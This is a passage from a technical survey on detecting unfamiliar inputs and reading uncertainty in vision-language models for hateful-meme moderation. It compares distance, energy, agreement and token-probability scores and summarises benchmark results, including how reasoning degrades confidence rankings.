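The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single oval cloud. Suppose the harmless posts form two groups, pet photos around −5 and news screenshots around 5 on some dimension. Their mean is 0, so a new post at 0 looks perfectly typical, although no training post lies anywhere near it. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this mistake:

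1. Scale every training embedding to length 1 and store it.
2. Scale the new post's embedding and compute its distance to every stored one.
3. Use the distance to the $k$-th closest as the score.

For vectors of length 1, the distance depends only on the cosine similarity to that neighbour:

$$d_k(v) = \lVert v - v_{(k)} \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(v, v_{(k)})}.$$

A similarity of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.4, and a similarity of 0.68 gives 0.8. With $k$ = 1, a single stray training post can make a new format look familiar. With $k$ = 50, a format with only 20 training examples can still look unfamiliar.

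Storing 100,000 embeddings of 512 numbers takes about 205 MB at 32 bits per number. Developers can add posts to the reference set without retraining, but they have to keep the set up to date.

### Energy and concept matching

Two other popular scores use the model's outputs and don't describe where the training data lie. The energy score, from 2020, combines all the logits. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, apply it to CLIP's similarities $s_j$ between an image and the descriptions of the known classes, with a temperature $\tau$:

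$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}.$$

Low energy means that the image matches at least one description well. Maximum concept matching (MCM) takes the largest softmax probability instead:

$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.01, this score equals CLIP's ordinary zero-shot confidence with a multiplier of 100. An image with similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 scores 0.73, and so does one with similarities of 0.16 and 0.15. Their energies are −26.3 and −16.3. The second is higher because that image matches neither description well.

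With only two descriptions, one hateful and one harmless, MCM ranks posts exactly as ordinary confidence does, whatever the temperature. To measure familiarity, MCM needs a longer list of descriptions that covers the training content, such as known templates and topics.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a variant that sets the highest similarity to zero and measures how much the energy rises. At a temperature of 0.01, this rise is almost exactly −ln(1 − MCM), so it again ranks inputs the same way as MCM. Any advantage over MCM has to come from another temperature or from changing several similarities, which their method allows.

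### Benchmarks for vision-language models

Researchers usually test these scores on a mix of images from known classes and images of other things. They report AUROC and FPR95. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on one large CLIP model, with ImageNet as the familiar data and six collections of unfamiliar photos.

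| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.897 | 45% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.901 | 57% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.913 | 43% |
| MCM | 0.925 | 35% |
| NegLabel, 10,000 extra words | 0.893 | 42% |
| NegLabel, 40,000 extra words | 0.923 | 35% |
| ClusterMine | 0.946 | 25% |

NegLabel adds words unrelated to the known classes and measures how much of the softmax probability stays on the known classes. ClusterMine does the same without a list of known classes. It groups the training images by similarity, labels each group with the word that CLIP matches to most images in the group, and treats the rest of the vocabulary as unrelated.

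The averages hide large differences between kinds of novelty. The Mahalanobis distance let through 90% of unfamiliar plant photos and 31% of textures, while MCM let through 16% and 41%, respectively. An operator can't pick a score from the average without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

Some benchmarks are also flawed. Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of Places, a collection widely used as unfamiliar data, overlaps in content with ImageNet. A detector that correctly accepts the overlapping images is scored as wrong. Adaloglou and colleagues left Places out, but several of the studies below include it.

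Large multimodal language models can help by suggesting what the unfamiliar content might be. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, LLaVA, to propose names of outlier classes. For outlier classes close to the known ones, LLaVA receives a typical image of each known class. For distant ones, GPT-4 first names broad categories for the known classes, and LLaVA proposes labels outside them. An image generator then illustrates the label least like the category, and LLaVA uses that picture to propose a final label. LLaVA does not process the test images. CLIP scores each one by taking its highest probability for a known class and subtracting a quarter of its highest probability for an outlier class.

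On photos of birds, cars, food and pets, mixed with four collections of unrelated images, the method had an average FPR95 of 1.4%, against 5.8% for MCM. But using the largest logit alone gave 1.6%, so most of the improvement did not require a language model. Using names that the same model proposed from text alone gave 1.7%.

In all these tests, "unfamiliar" means outside a list of class names, even though CLIP has probably seen many plants and textures during pretraining. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) notes that models like CLIP have changed both the definition of the problem and the benchmarks.

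In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that new categories are the wrong test for models with undisclosed training data and an open vocabulary. They look instead for common objects that are incidental to a scene or have an unusual form. CLIP-like models pick out candidates by how weakly an object's name matches the image, and people check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them on "hard" cases that several models agreed on. The ten models tested did notably worse on unfamiliar examples than on familiar ones. Part of that drop may come from choosing images that similar models already found difficult. The benchmark measures whether models answer correctly, not whether they can flag an image as unfamiliar.

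### Which embedding to use

An image-text post offers several embeddings, and each is sensitive to different kinds of novelty.

| Embedding | Kinds of novelty it can reveal | Kinds it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image vector | New templates and visual styles | New slang in a separate caption |
| Text vector | New slang and topics | Anything new in the picture |
| Image and text vectors side by side | Both of these and some new pairings | A small change in one half |
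| Last layer of a fine-tuned joint model | Changes in features that matter for the task | Features that training gave it no reason to keep |
| Intermediate layers of the image encoder | Textures and traces of processing | New meanings |

Averaging the image and text vectors, as the simple classifier in the first section does, is a risky way to measure distance from the training data. Very different pairs can have the same average, so a pair unlike any in the training data may still appear close to it.

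Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested intermediate layers on seven kinds of image encoder. A single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one, but combinations of layers often did. Their method computes the MCM score at each layer and averages the scores over a set of layers that always includes the last. The set is chosen using only familiar images, by picking the combination whose scores on those images are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram.

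With ImageNet as the familiar data, this method cut average FPR95 from 42% to 31% for one common CLIP model and from 46% to 29% for another. For the first model, FPR95 fell from 57% to 26% on textures but rose from 37% to 46% on one scene dataset. The gains were less reliable for newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, and the best layers differed from one familiar dataset to another. The method is worth trying on fakes because image generators may leave fine texture-like traces, but the experiments didn't test any fakes.

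### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's image and text vectors share a space but occupy separate regions of it, a pattern known as the modality gap. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, trace it to the training loss. For an image vector $i$ and its caption $t$, the loss is

$$-\frac{i \cdot t}{\tau} + \log \sum_j e^{i \cdot t_j/\tau},$$

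where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The term $-i \cdot t/\tau$ pulls the image towards its own caption, while the sum pushes it away from every caption, including its own. With a small temperature, a slight lead for the right caption is enough to make the loss low. Training never requires a matching image and caption to be close in absolute terms.

If a developer puts image and caption vectors into one reference set, nearly all of an image's nearest neighbours will therefore be images. Each kind of vector needs its own reference set and threshold.

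The gap also weakens scores that compare images only with text. An unfamiliar photo can be close to a class description just because of where the image and text regions lie. Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, added an image prototype for each class, the average vector of its training images. They then averaged two MCM scores, one computed with the text descriptions and one with the image prototypes. With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, average FPR95 over four unfamiliar collections fell from 32.6% to 24.2%, and AUROC rose from 0.945 to 0.958.

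The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because the image prototypes use all the training images and the text descriptions use none. But it suggests that an operator with labelled posts should use them as a reference instead of relying on written descriptions alone.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

A post can combine a familiar picture with a familiar caption in a way that no training post does. Suppose it has the same picture as training post A and the same caption as training post B. Separate scores for picture and caption are both zero. If the developer joins the two vectors end to end, the score is zero only when a single training post matches both the picture and the caption. If A's caption and B's picture are each at a distance of 1 from the new post's, the new post is at a distance of 1 from both A and B.

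This detects new combinations of image and text, but most memes are new combinations, because people reuse a template to put different words on it. Many harmless posts would therefore also score high.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *'No' Matters*, studied a simpler kind of combination, images paired with the wrong dialogue. Their score for an image $I$ and a text $T$ is

$$g = s(T, I)^{\gamma}\,\big(\alpha\, s_I + (1-\alpha)\, s_T\big),$$

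where $s(T, I)$ is the CLIP similarity between them, and $s_I$ and $s_T$ measure how well each one fits the known labels. The similarity was around 0.25 for matched pairs and 0.15 for mismatched ones. If both halves fit the known labels with a score of 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 1, a matched pair scores 0.20 and a mismatched pair scores 0.12.

The main test paired photos with question-and-answer dialogues about them. Gao and colleagues treated every pair about animals as unfamiliar and added 10,000 mismatched pairs. The table shows FPR95 averaged over several ways of computing $s_I$ and $s_T$ from the best-fitting label.

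| Average FPR95 | Image only | Dialogue only | Both, without similarity | Both, with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mismatched pairs | 52% | 62% | 49% | 58% |
| With mismatched pairs | 62% | 70% | – | 59% |

Multiplying by the similarity made detection worse when there were no mismatched pairs to find, because the image and text in an unfamiliar pair can still match, as a photo of a horse does with a conversation about horses. On a second dataset, whose texts matched the images only loosely to begin with, the combined score raised average AUROC from 0.64 for images alone to 0.73 but did not lower FPR95.

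Meme captions usually comment on a picture without describing it, so low similarity between caption and image is normal. For example, "Love the way you smell today" describes neither a picture of a skunk nor one of a rose. A similarity term may be more useful for a news photo reused with an unrelated claim.

Earlier work on video measured disagreement between kinds of input. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs using several modalities, with over 85,000 clips of people's actions in video, optical flow (the motion between frames) and audio. On one dataset, the researchers added up the absolute differences between the class probabilities from video and those from optical flow. This sum, which can range from 0 to 2, averaged 0.63 for familiar actions and 1.42 for new ones.

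They also tested standard scores on combined video and optical flow, holding out some of each dataset's actions as unfamiliar.

| AUROC | HMDB51 | UCF101 | EPIC-Kitchens | Kinetics-600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Energy | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

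The Mahalanobis distance was among the best scores on UCF101 but worse than guessing on EPIC-Kitchens and Kinetics-600, where it tended to rate new actions as more familiar than known ones. Testing it only on UCF101 would not have revealed this problem.

Dong and colleagues then trained the model so that its predictions from the two inputs matched on the probability of the right class and differed on the others. With the largest class probability as the score, FPR95 fell from 22% to 7% on UCF101 but only from 64% to 63% on Kinetics-600. This training can't work for a choice between "hateful" and "harmless", because two predictions that match on the probability of one class also match on the other.

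### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The main objection to these scores is that distance from the training data and error are different things.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Post embeds near the training data | A pet photo with a friendly caption. It skips review, which it didn't need. | A fake from a new generator that embeds like a real photograph. It skips review and the error stands. |
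| Post embeds far from the training data | A new template with a well-known slur. It takes up a review that changes nothing. | A new hate symbol that the model calls harmless. Review corrects the error. |

In the running example, a tenth of posts are in new formats, and the model is right on 60% of those. It makes 400 errors on the 1,000 unfamiliar posts and 720 on the 9,000 familiar ones. A perfect detector of new formats, used alone to choose 500 posts for review, would find about 200 errors, a review efficiency of 40% compared with 11% for random selection. But even if reviewers could judge all 1,000 unfamiliar posts, they would not see the 720 errors on familiar ones.

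*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested an imaginary detector that always knows which images are unfamiliar, using two small image classifiers and 27 collections of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most tests. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker.

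It also rejected many correct predictions. In one example, a classifier was right on 94% of the original images and 80% of brightened ones. Rejecting all the brightened images would discard four correct predictions for every error. A platform would have the same problem with screenshots and recompressed copies that its classifier handles well. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) therefore defines the goal as accepting correct predictions on such images and rejecting wrong predictions on any image. It finds that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are poorly suited to that goal. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which covers models that combine several kinds of input, cites other studies with the same result.

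Distance scores can also fail to detect inputs unlike the training data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to pick out photos of dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the classifier to learn features that separate dogs from cats. They did not test deepfakes, but the same reasoning applies. A detector that has learned the traces of older generators may place a fake without those traces among the real photographs.

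To find out how well any distance score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with a very large encoder trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from a carefully chosen set of new classes was more than 5 points below perfect.

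Actual scores fall well below that limit because they also include irrelevant dimensions. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse, and finding them required examples of that novelty. In another test, gradually replacing the measured covariance with equal variances improved detection, even though equal variances described the training data less accurately. The weighting that separates the two points in the worked case can therefore make detection worse.

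### Better embeddings and a second score

One way to address the objection is to train the embedding for the task. Kim and Hwang fine-tune both of CLIP's encoders and multiply the sum term in its loss by $1-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.1. This pushes images and captions apart less strongly, so familiar images move closer to the descriptions of their classes and are easier to distinguish from unrelated words. Combined with NegLabel, the method outperformed the others they tested on ImageNet benchmarks and also classified familiar images more accurately.

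For moderation, a developer could train an embedding to preserve the features that matter for likely kinds of novelty, such as the processing traces in generated images. This would help with generators that leave similar traces, but not with novelty the developer didn't foresee. Li and colleagues' dog photos show the risk of keeping only the features that separate today's classes. The way to find out which embedding works is to keep whole generators or templates out of training and test on them.

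The choice of reference data also matters. Guérin and colleagues drew boxes around the training embeddings and flagged any input that fell outside them. Leaving out training images the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of flags that were correct.

The other reply is to use a distance score alongside an error score, not in place of one. Li, Sha and colleagues (*From Misclassifications to Outliers*, 2026) accept a prediction only if it passes one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier, using unfamiliar images that were either similar to ImageNet (near) or clearly different (far). The table gives selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, which is the share of familiar images accepted. Accepting any unfamiliar image counts as an error.

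| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability alone | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis alone | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Largest class probability and Mahalanobis | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Nearest neighbour alone | 26.1% | 10.3% |
| Largest class probability and nearest neighbour | 22.9% | 7.9% |
| Energy alone | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| Largest class probability and energy | 24.1% | 9.8% |

Neither distance score alone beat the largest class probability, but adding either one to it reduced the risk, especially on images far from the training data. Adding energy barely helped, perhaps because it is computed from the same logits as the class probability. On a smaller CIFAR-100 classifier, however, energy helped more than the Mahalanobis distance did.

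These figures are optimistic because the metric uses the thresholds that work best on the test data at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can't make the result worse. In a stricter test on CIFAR-100, the researchers fixed the thresholds using one unfamiliar dataset and measured F1 with another. The pair scored 26.0, a small gain over class probability alone (24.4) and a variant of the energy score alone (24.9).

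Moderation may benefit less than one would expect from the table. The unfamiliar images in these tests belong to classes the model wasn't trained to recognize, so every prediction on them is wrong. A meme in a new format is still either hateful or harmless, and the model may well classify it correctly.

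## Reading uncertainty from models that generate answers

Distance scores need a model's embeddings, which a company's API may not provide. An operator who classifies memes with a generative VLM can also read uncertainty from the model's answers. How well this works depends on the prompt, especially on whether the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

### Asking for a verdict

The simplest prompt contains the meme and asks for one of two answers. *Beyond Hate* (2026) asks LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-5.1 whether a meme is "Hateful" or "Neutral". *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (Lang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks Qwen2.5-VL-72B to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) asks for a label and a confidence between 0 and 1 in a machine-readable format.

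Other prompts ask for reasoning first. The prompt in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) defines hate, then tells the model to describe the image, give the literal meaning of the text and explain how the two interact. The model must then state its confidence as a percentage before answering "Hateful" or "Not Hateful", so the percentage refers to an answer it has not yet written.

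Software also needs a rule for replies that contain no verdict, such as refusals. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) treats an unreadable reply, an empty answer or a missing confidence as an abstention. In moderation, the same rule would send the post to a reviewer.

### Scores, access and cost

The probability of the answer token, described in the first section, is calculated by comparing the logits of only the two permitted labels. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, avoid generating a full reply by writing its start themselves, up to where the label belongs, and taking the logits for the next token. Ortiz obtained similar numbers for Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that returns the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

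Discarding all tokens except the labels can hide a refusal. If the next token is "Hateful" with probability 0.45, "Neutral" with 0.15 and the start of a refusal with 0.40, the score for "Hateful" after rescaling the two labels to sum to 1 is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. An operator should also record the discarded probability, which is 0.40 here.

If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs:

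$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_l P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $y_l$ is the label's $l$-th token. Longer labels tend to get lower products, so 0 and 1 are safer labels than "Hateful" and "Not Hateful". As with ensembles, the entropy of two label probabilities adds nothing to the ranking.

Agreement needs only the text of the answers. The operator samples $K$ answers $a^{(k)}$ to the same prompt and computes the share that match the most common answer, $A^*$:

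$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a^{(k)} = A^*].$$

Semantic entropy extends this to free text, where "a skunk" and "it's a skunk" should count as the same answer. A second model groups the sampled answers by meaning. In the version that needs no logits, the score is the entropy of the groups' shares $q_c$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c.$$

A model can also rate its own answer. It can state a number, as in the prompts above, or answer a second question about whether its first answer was correct. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, turn the second version into a score using the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

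$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

The last option is a separate model that reads the post and the answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The table shows what each score would require on the platform from the running example, assuming ten samples for the scores that use sampling.

| Score | Access needed | Model calls for 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Logits | 10,000 |
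| Stated number | Text | 10,000 |
| Yes-or-no self-check | Logits | 20,000 |
| Agreement | Text | 100,000 |
| Semantic entropy | Text | 100,000, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Separate scorer | Text | 10,000, plus 10,000 to the scorer |

### Ten verdicts on one meme

If the model judges the skunk meme ten times and answers "hateful" seven times and "benign" three times, agreement is 0.7 and semantic entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits. With one-word verdicts, the groups are just the two labels, so semantic entropy ranks posts exactly as agreement does and the comparisons are unnecessary.

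With ten samples and two labels, agreement can take only six values, from 0.5 to 1, and many posts will tie at 1. If the model answers "hateful" 90% of the time, all ten verdicts will still match in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰). The operator needs another score to break these ties.

The sampling temperature, which divides the logits as in calibration, also affects how often the verdicts agree. A label with a probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1 comes up 77% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all ten verdicts should match.

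If the model answers directly, agreement between samples is only a noisy estimate of the token probability, and one call with access to logits gives a better score than ten calls without it. If the model reasons first, agreement no longer estimates the token probability from a single sample, because each sample follows a different line of reasoning. Suppose seven samples end in "hateful" and three in "benign", and each final word has a probability of 0.98 given the reasoning before it. The token probability from any one sample is 0.98, while agreement is 0.7.

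### Reasoning before the answer

Welch and colleagues measured this effect in March 2026. They ran Gemma 3 (4B), InternVL3 (9B) and two sizes of Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B) with and without an instruction to think step by step, and sampled ten answers per question to measure agreement. They used four datasets: Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds), OK-VQA (questions about photos that require outside knowledge), MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions presented as images) and MathVista (maths problems with figures).

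The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, first without reasoning and then with it. The scores are prediction rejection ratios, where 1 means a perfect error ranking and 0 means a random one.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Token probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| OK-VQA | 56% → 52% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
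| MMMU-Pro | 38% → 46% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| MathVista | 64% → 70% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Reasoning raised this model's accuracy on only two of the four datasets. For all four models, it made token probability a worse ranking on every dataset, while agreement improved on the three question-answering datasets and got worse on the pet photos.

Welch and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty by agreement among several answers when a model reasons. Their results suggest, however, that an operator who only wants to rank errors may do better without reasoning. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the token probability of one direct answer ranked errors better than agreement among ten reasoned answers did.

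Reasoning is worth its drawbacks when it makes the model much more accurate. Welch and colleagues also report the chance that a system both accepts an answer and gets it wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, this chance fell from 14.3% with direct answers and token probability to 6.8% with reasoned answers and agreement. On the pet photos, the same change raised it from 5.6% to 10.0%.

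Welch and colleagues argue that reasoning makes token probability a worse measure of uncertainty because the reasoning usually settles on an answer before the model gives it. The final token then mostly repeats what came before, so its probability reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right. They call this implicit answer conditioning. In one example, the right answer is 2 inches and the model answers 3 with or without reasoning, but its confidence rises as the reasoning converges on 3. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the effect, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. Confidence was higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers.

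To test the explanation, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning contained its final answer. They masked every mention of that answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. Token probability's rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers stayed the same, so a change in accuracy can't explain the difference.

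An operator could try the same masking on memes, but removing the word "hateful" may not be enough, because a sentence such as "the caption insults a religious group" reveals the verdict without that word.

Chegini and colleagues found a similar problem in safety classification, which is closer to moderation, though their models read only text. They fine-tuned Llama 3 (8B) to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. With false alarms limited to 1%, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning raised its accuracy at the ordinary threshold. In one example, a Llama model's probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

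Averaging the scores a model gives with and without reasoning may combine the benefits of both modes. Chegini and colleagues tested this on a different task, detecting answers that their source documents don't support. On one dataset, the model caught 27% of these answers without reasoning, 71% with reasoning and 79% with the averaged score, again at a 1% false alarm rate.

The same study compared token probability with stated confidence, using the model QwQ-32B on nine safety datasets. At a 1% false alarm rate and without reasoning, token probability caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average and stated confidence caught 10.0%. On five of the datasets, stated confidence caught none, probably because the model gives only a few different confidence values. If 3% of harmless texts share the highest score, any threshold that flags something also flags at least 3% of harmless texts, which exceeds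 the 1% limit. With reasoning, token probability caught 16.8% and stated confidence caught 15.5%.

These results favour asking for the verdict first, reading its probability, and then asking for an explanation if reviewers want one. *Learn Before You Judge* reports a related problem in training, where learning from explanations and labels together can make a model worse at detecting hateful memes than simple fine-tuning on labels alone.

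### Uncertainty from the image, the text or both

Most of these experiments test whether a score predicts errors. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether the score rises when the input is unclear, and whether the increase depends on which part is unclear. They released the benchmark in February 2026 and have since revised it.

Wang and colleagues took their main data from VizWiz, a collection of photos that blind people took and asked questions about. Ten people answered each question, and annotators recorded why the answers differed. Wang and colleagues used these records to select 150 clear items, 150 with a poor image, 150 with a vague or subjective question, and 122 where the problem lies in the combination of image and question. In 113 of those 122, the question could refer to more than one thing in the photo.

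The table shows how well several scores separated each unclear group from the clear items, measured by AUROC. BICR is a trained probe that takes the model's internal values as input.

| Model and score | Image | Text | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token probability | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BICR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
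| Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the token probability of one answer did as well as the semantic entropy of ten answers, within margins of error of 0.04 to 0.07. For eight of the nine models tested, semantic entropy had its lowest AUROC on the combined problems. BICR was close to guessing on these problems, though it was among the best scores on the other two groups. An operator should therefore test a score on memes whose meaning depends on image and text together, as well as on blurry pictures and odd captions.

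An uncertainty score that detects unclear inputs can still miss errors. In a second test, Wang and colleagues altered images or questions about computer-generated scenes and looked for questions that the model answered correctly before the change but incorrectly after it. Speckled noise caused Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make such errors on 40.9% of questions about object attributes. The change in uncertainty score had a significant positive correlation with new errors in only 693 of 1,902 test settings, and its median AUROC for identifying these errors was 0.60.

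Part of this weakness comes from small samples, since 597 of the settings had fewer than ten new errors. The score after the alteration had a median AUROC of 0.69, better than the change in score. Using the score alone suits moderation, where the operator usually has only one version of a post.

Wang and colleagues also found that some scores may look good because they track the length of the answer. When a photo is too blurry, many models write a refusal, which is longer than an ordinary answer. For Gemma 4 12B, 71% of answers about poor images were refusals, compared with 3% for clear items. Answer length alone identified the poor images with an AUROC of 0.87, while semantic entropy reached 0.77. When they controlled for length, the best sampling-based score fell to 0.67. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell to 0.51, no better than guessing. A comparison with answer length is an easy check on any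 score computed from free text.

### When evidence is missing

In a January 2026 study, Ortiz tested whether a model's confidence falls when it is given fewer frames of a video. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions from up to 18 frames per video, and then from only 6. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804, but its average token probability rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

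Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track the amount of evidence. This is true, but the lost frames also made little difference to the answers. The error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, about as much as stated confidence fell. With a fixed threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 64% to 54% while the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%, which is close to the desired behaviour for a deferral system.

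Token probability did worse. When the model received frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy with the token-probability prompt fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The model's overconfidence, the gap between its average probability and its accuracy, nearly doubled from 4.7 to 8.8 percentage points.

The model stated its confidence using only a few round numbers, which made coverage hard to control. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.92 cut coverage from 63% to 17%. An operator with a fixed review capacity would struggle to reach 95% coverage with such a score.

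Another approach is to let the model decline to answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on simulated physics videos, some with the outcome hidden and some with a question that had no answer. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the models declined 3% to 49% of the unanswerable items. When told to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, they declined 34% to 86%. Most still answered nearly all the answerable questions, but Gemma 4 E4B declined 26% of them.

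The instruction works partly because the model already holds information about whether a video is answerable. A simple classifier trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal values could tell answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91. In the study by Pramono and colleagues, reasoning again had mixed effects, raising the share of unanswerable items that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined from 34% to 49% but lowering Qwen3-VL's share from 38% to 29%.

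For memes, the operator could allow a third label, such as "unclear", and use its probability to choose posts for review. This would help most when the model can't read a caption or identify a symbol, and less when it confidently misreads the meme.

### SIEVES and other separate scorers

Rodriguez and Rohrbach developed SIEVES, published in April 2026, for models whose logits are unavailable. The answering model has to zoom in on the image and return the crops it used. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then reads the question, image, reasoning, crops and answer, and produces three scores between 0 and 1:

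- correctness, for whether the answer is right
- localisation, for whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image
- coherence, for whether the answer fits what the crops show.

The final confidence is a weighted sum of three scores, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer that looks right but rests on the wrong part of the image might score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.61.

SIEVES trained its scorer on answers from one open model, Pixel-Reasoner, and then applied it unchanged to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison was an otherwise identical scorer trained only on correctness. With errors limited to 20% of accepted answers, SIEVES could accept 11.7% of o3's answers to the VizWiz questions, and the comparison scorer could accept almost none. Averaged over seven error limits from 1% to 30%, SIEVES could accept 12.4% of answers and the comparison scorer 3.7%.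 On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large photos, the averages were 70.8% and 61.0%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from localisation. With Pixel-Reasoner, coverage averaged 24.1% over five datasets with correctness alone and 27.0% when localisation was added. Adding coherence as well left it at 27.0%.

SIEVES is much cheaper than sampling. Answering 100 questions once cost $1.85 on average, and scoring the answers added less than a cent, while sampling five answers per question cost $9.83. SIEVES achieved higher average coverage than five-sample agreement on two datasets and lower on the other two. Weighting each sampled answer's vote by its SIEVES score did best on all four.

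A separate scorer doesn't always need training. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a CLIP-style model to measure how well a generated caption matches the image. This similarity alone predicted errors weakly. Comparing the caption with the captions of similar images and with alternative captions for the same image improved the predictions. For a one-word verdict, using the similarity alone would be zero-shot classification with CLIP. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) combines the ambiguity of the image and text embeddings with the variety of the sampled answers.

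### From question answering to memes

With one-word verdicts, token probability is easy to read, answer length hardly varies, and semantic entropy reduces to agreement among sampled answers. It is less clear whether reasoning would help. Judging a meme takes more inference than naming a dog breed, but Chegini and colleagues' results on safety labels suggest that reasoning can harm the ranking even when it improves accuracy.

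Lang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on memes. They measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's direct verdicts on the Hateful Memes training set and on MAMI, another meme collection, counting only verdicts whose probability exceeded a threshold. Across the ten thresholds they tried, accuracy rose with the threshold on both datasets. Their method then uses the most confident fifth of the verdicts as examples for judging harder memes. Choosing a random fifth instead lowered the method's accuracy on Hateful Memes from 75.8% to 70.8%.

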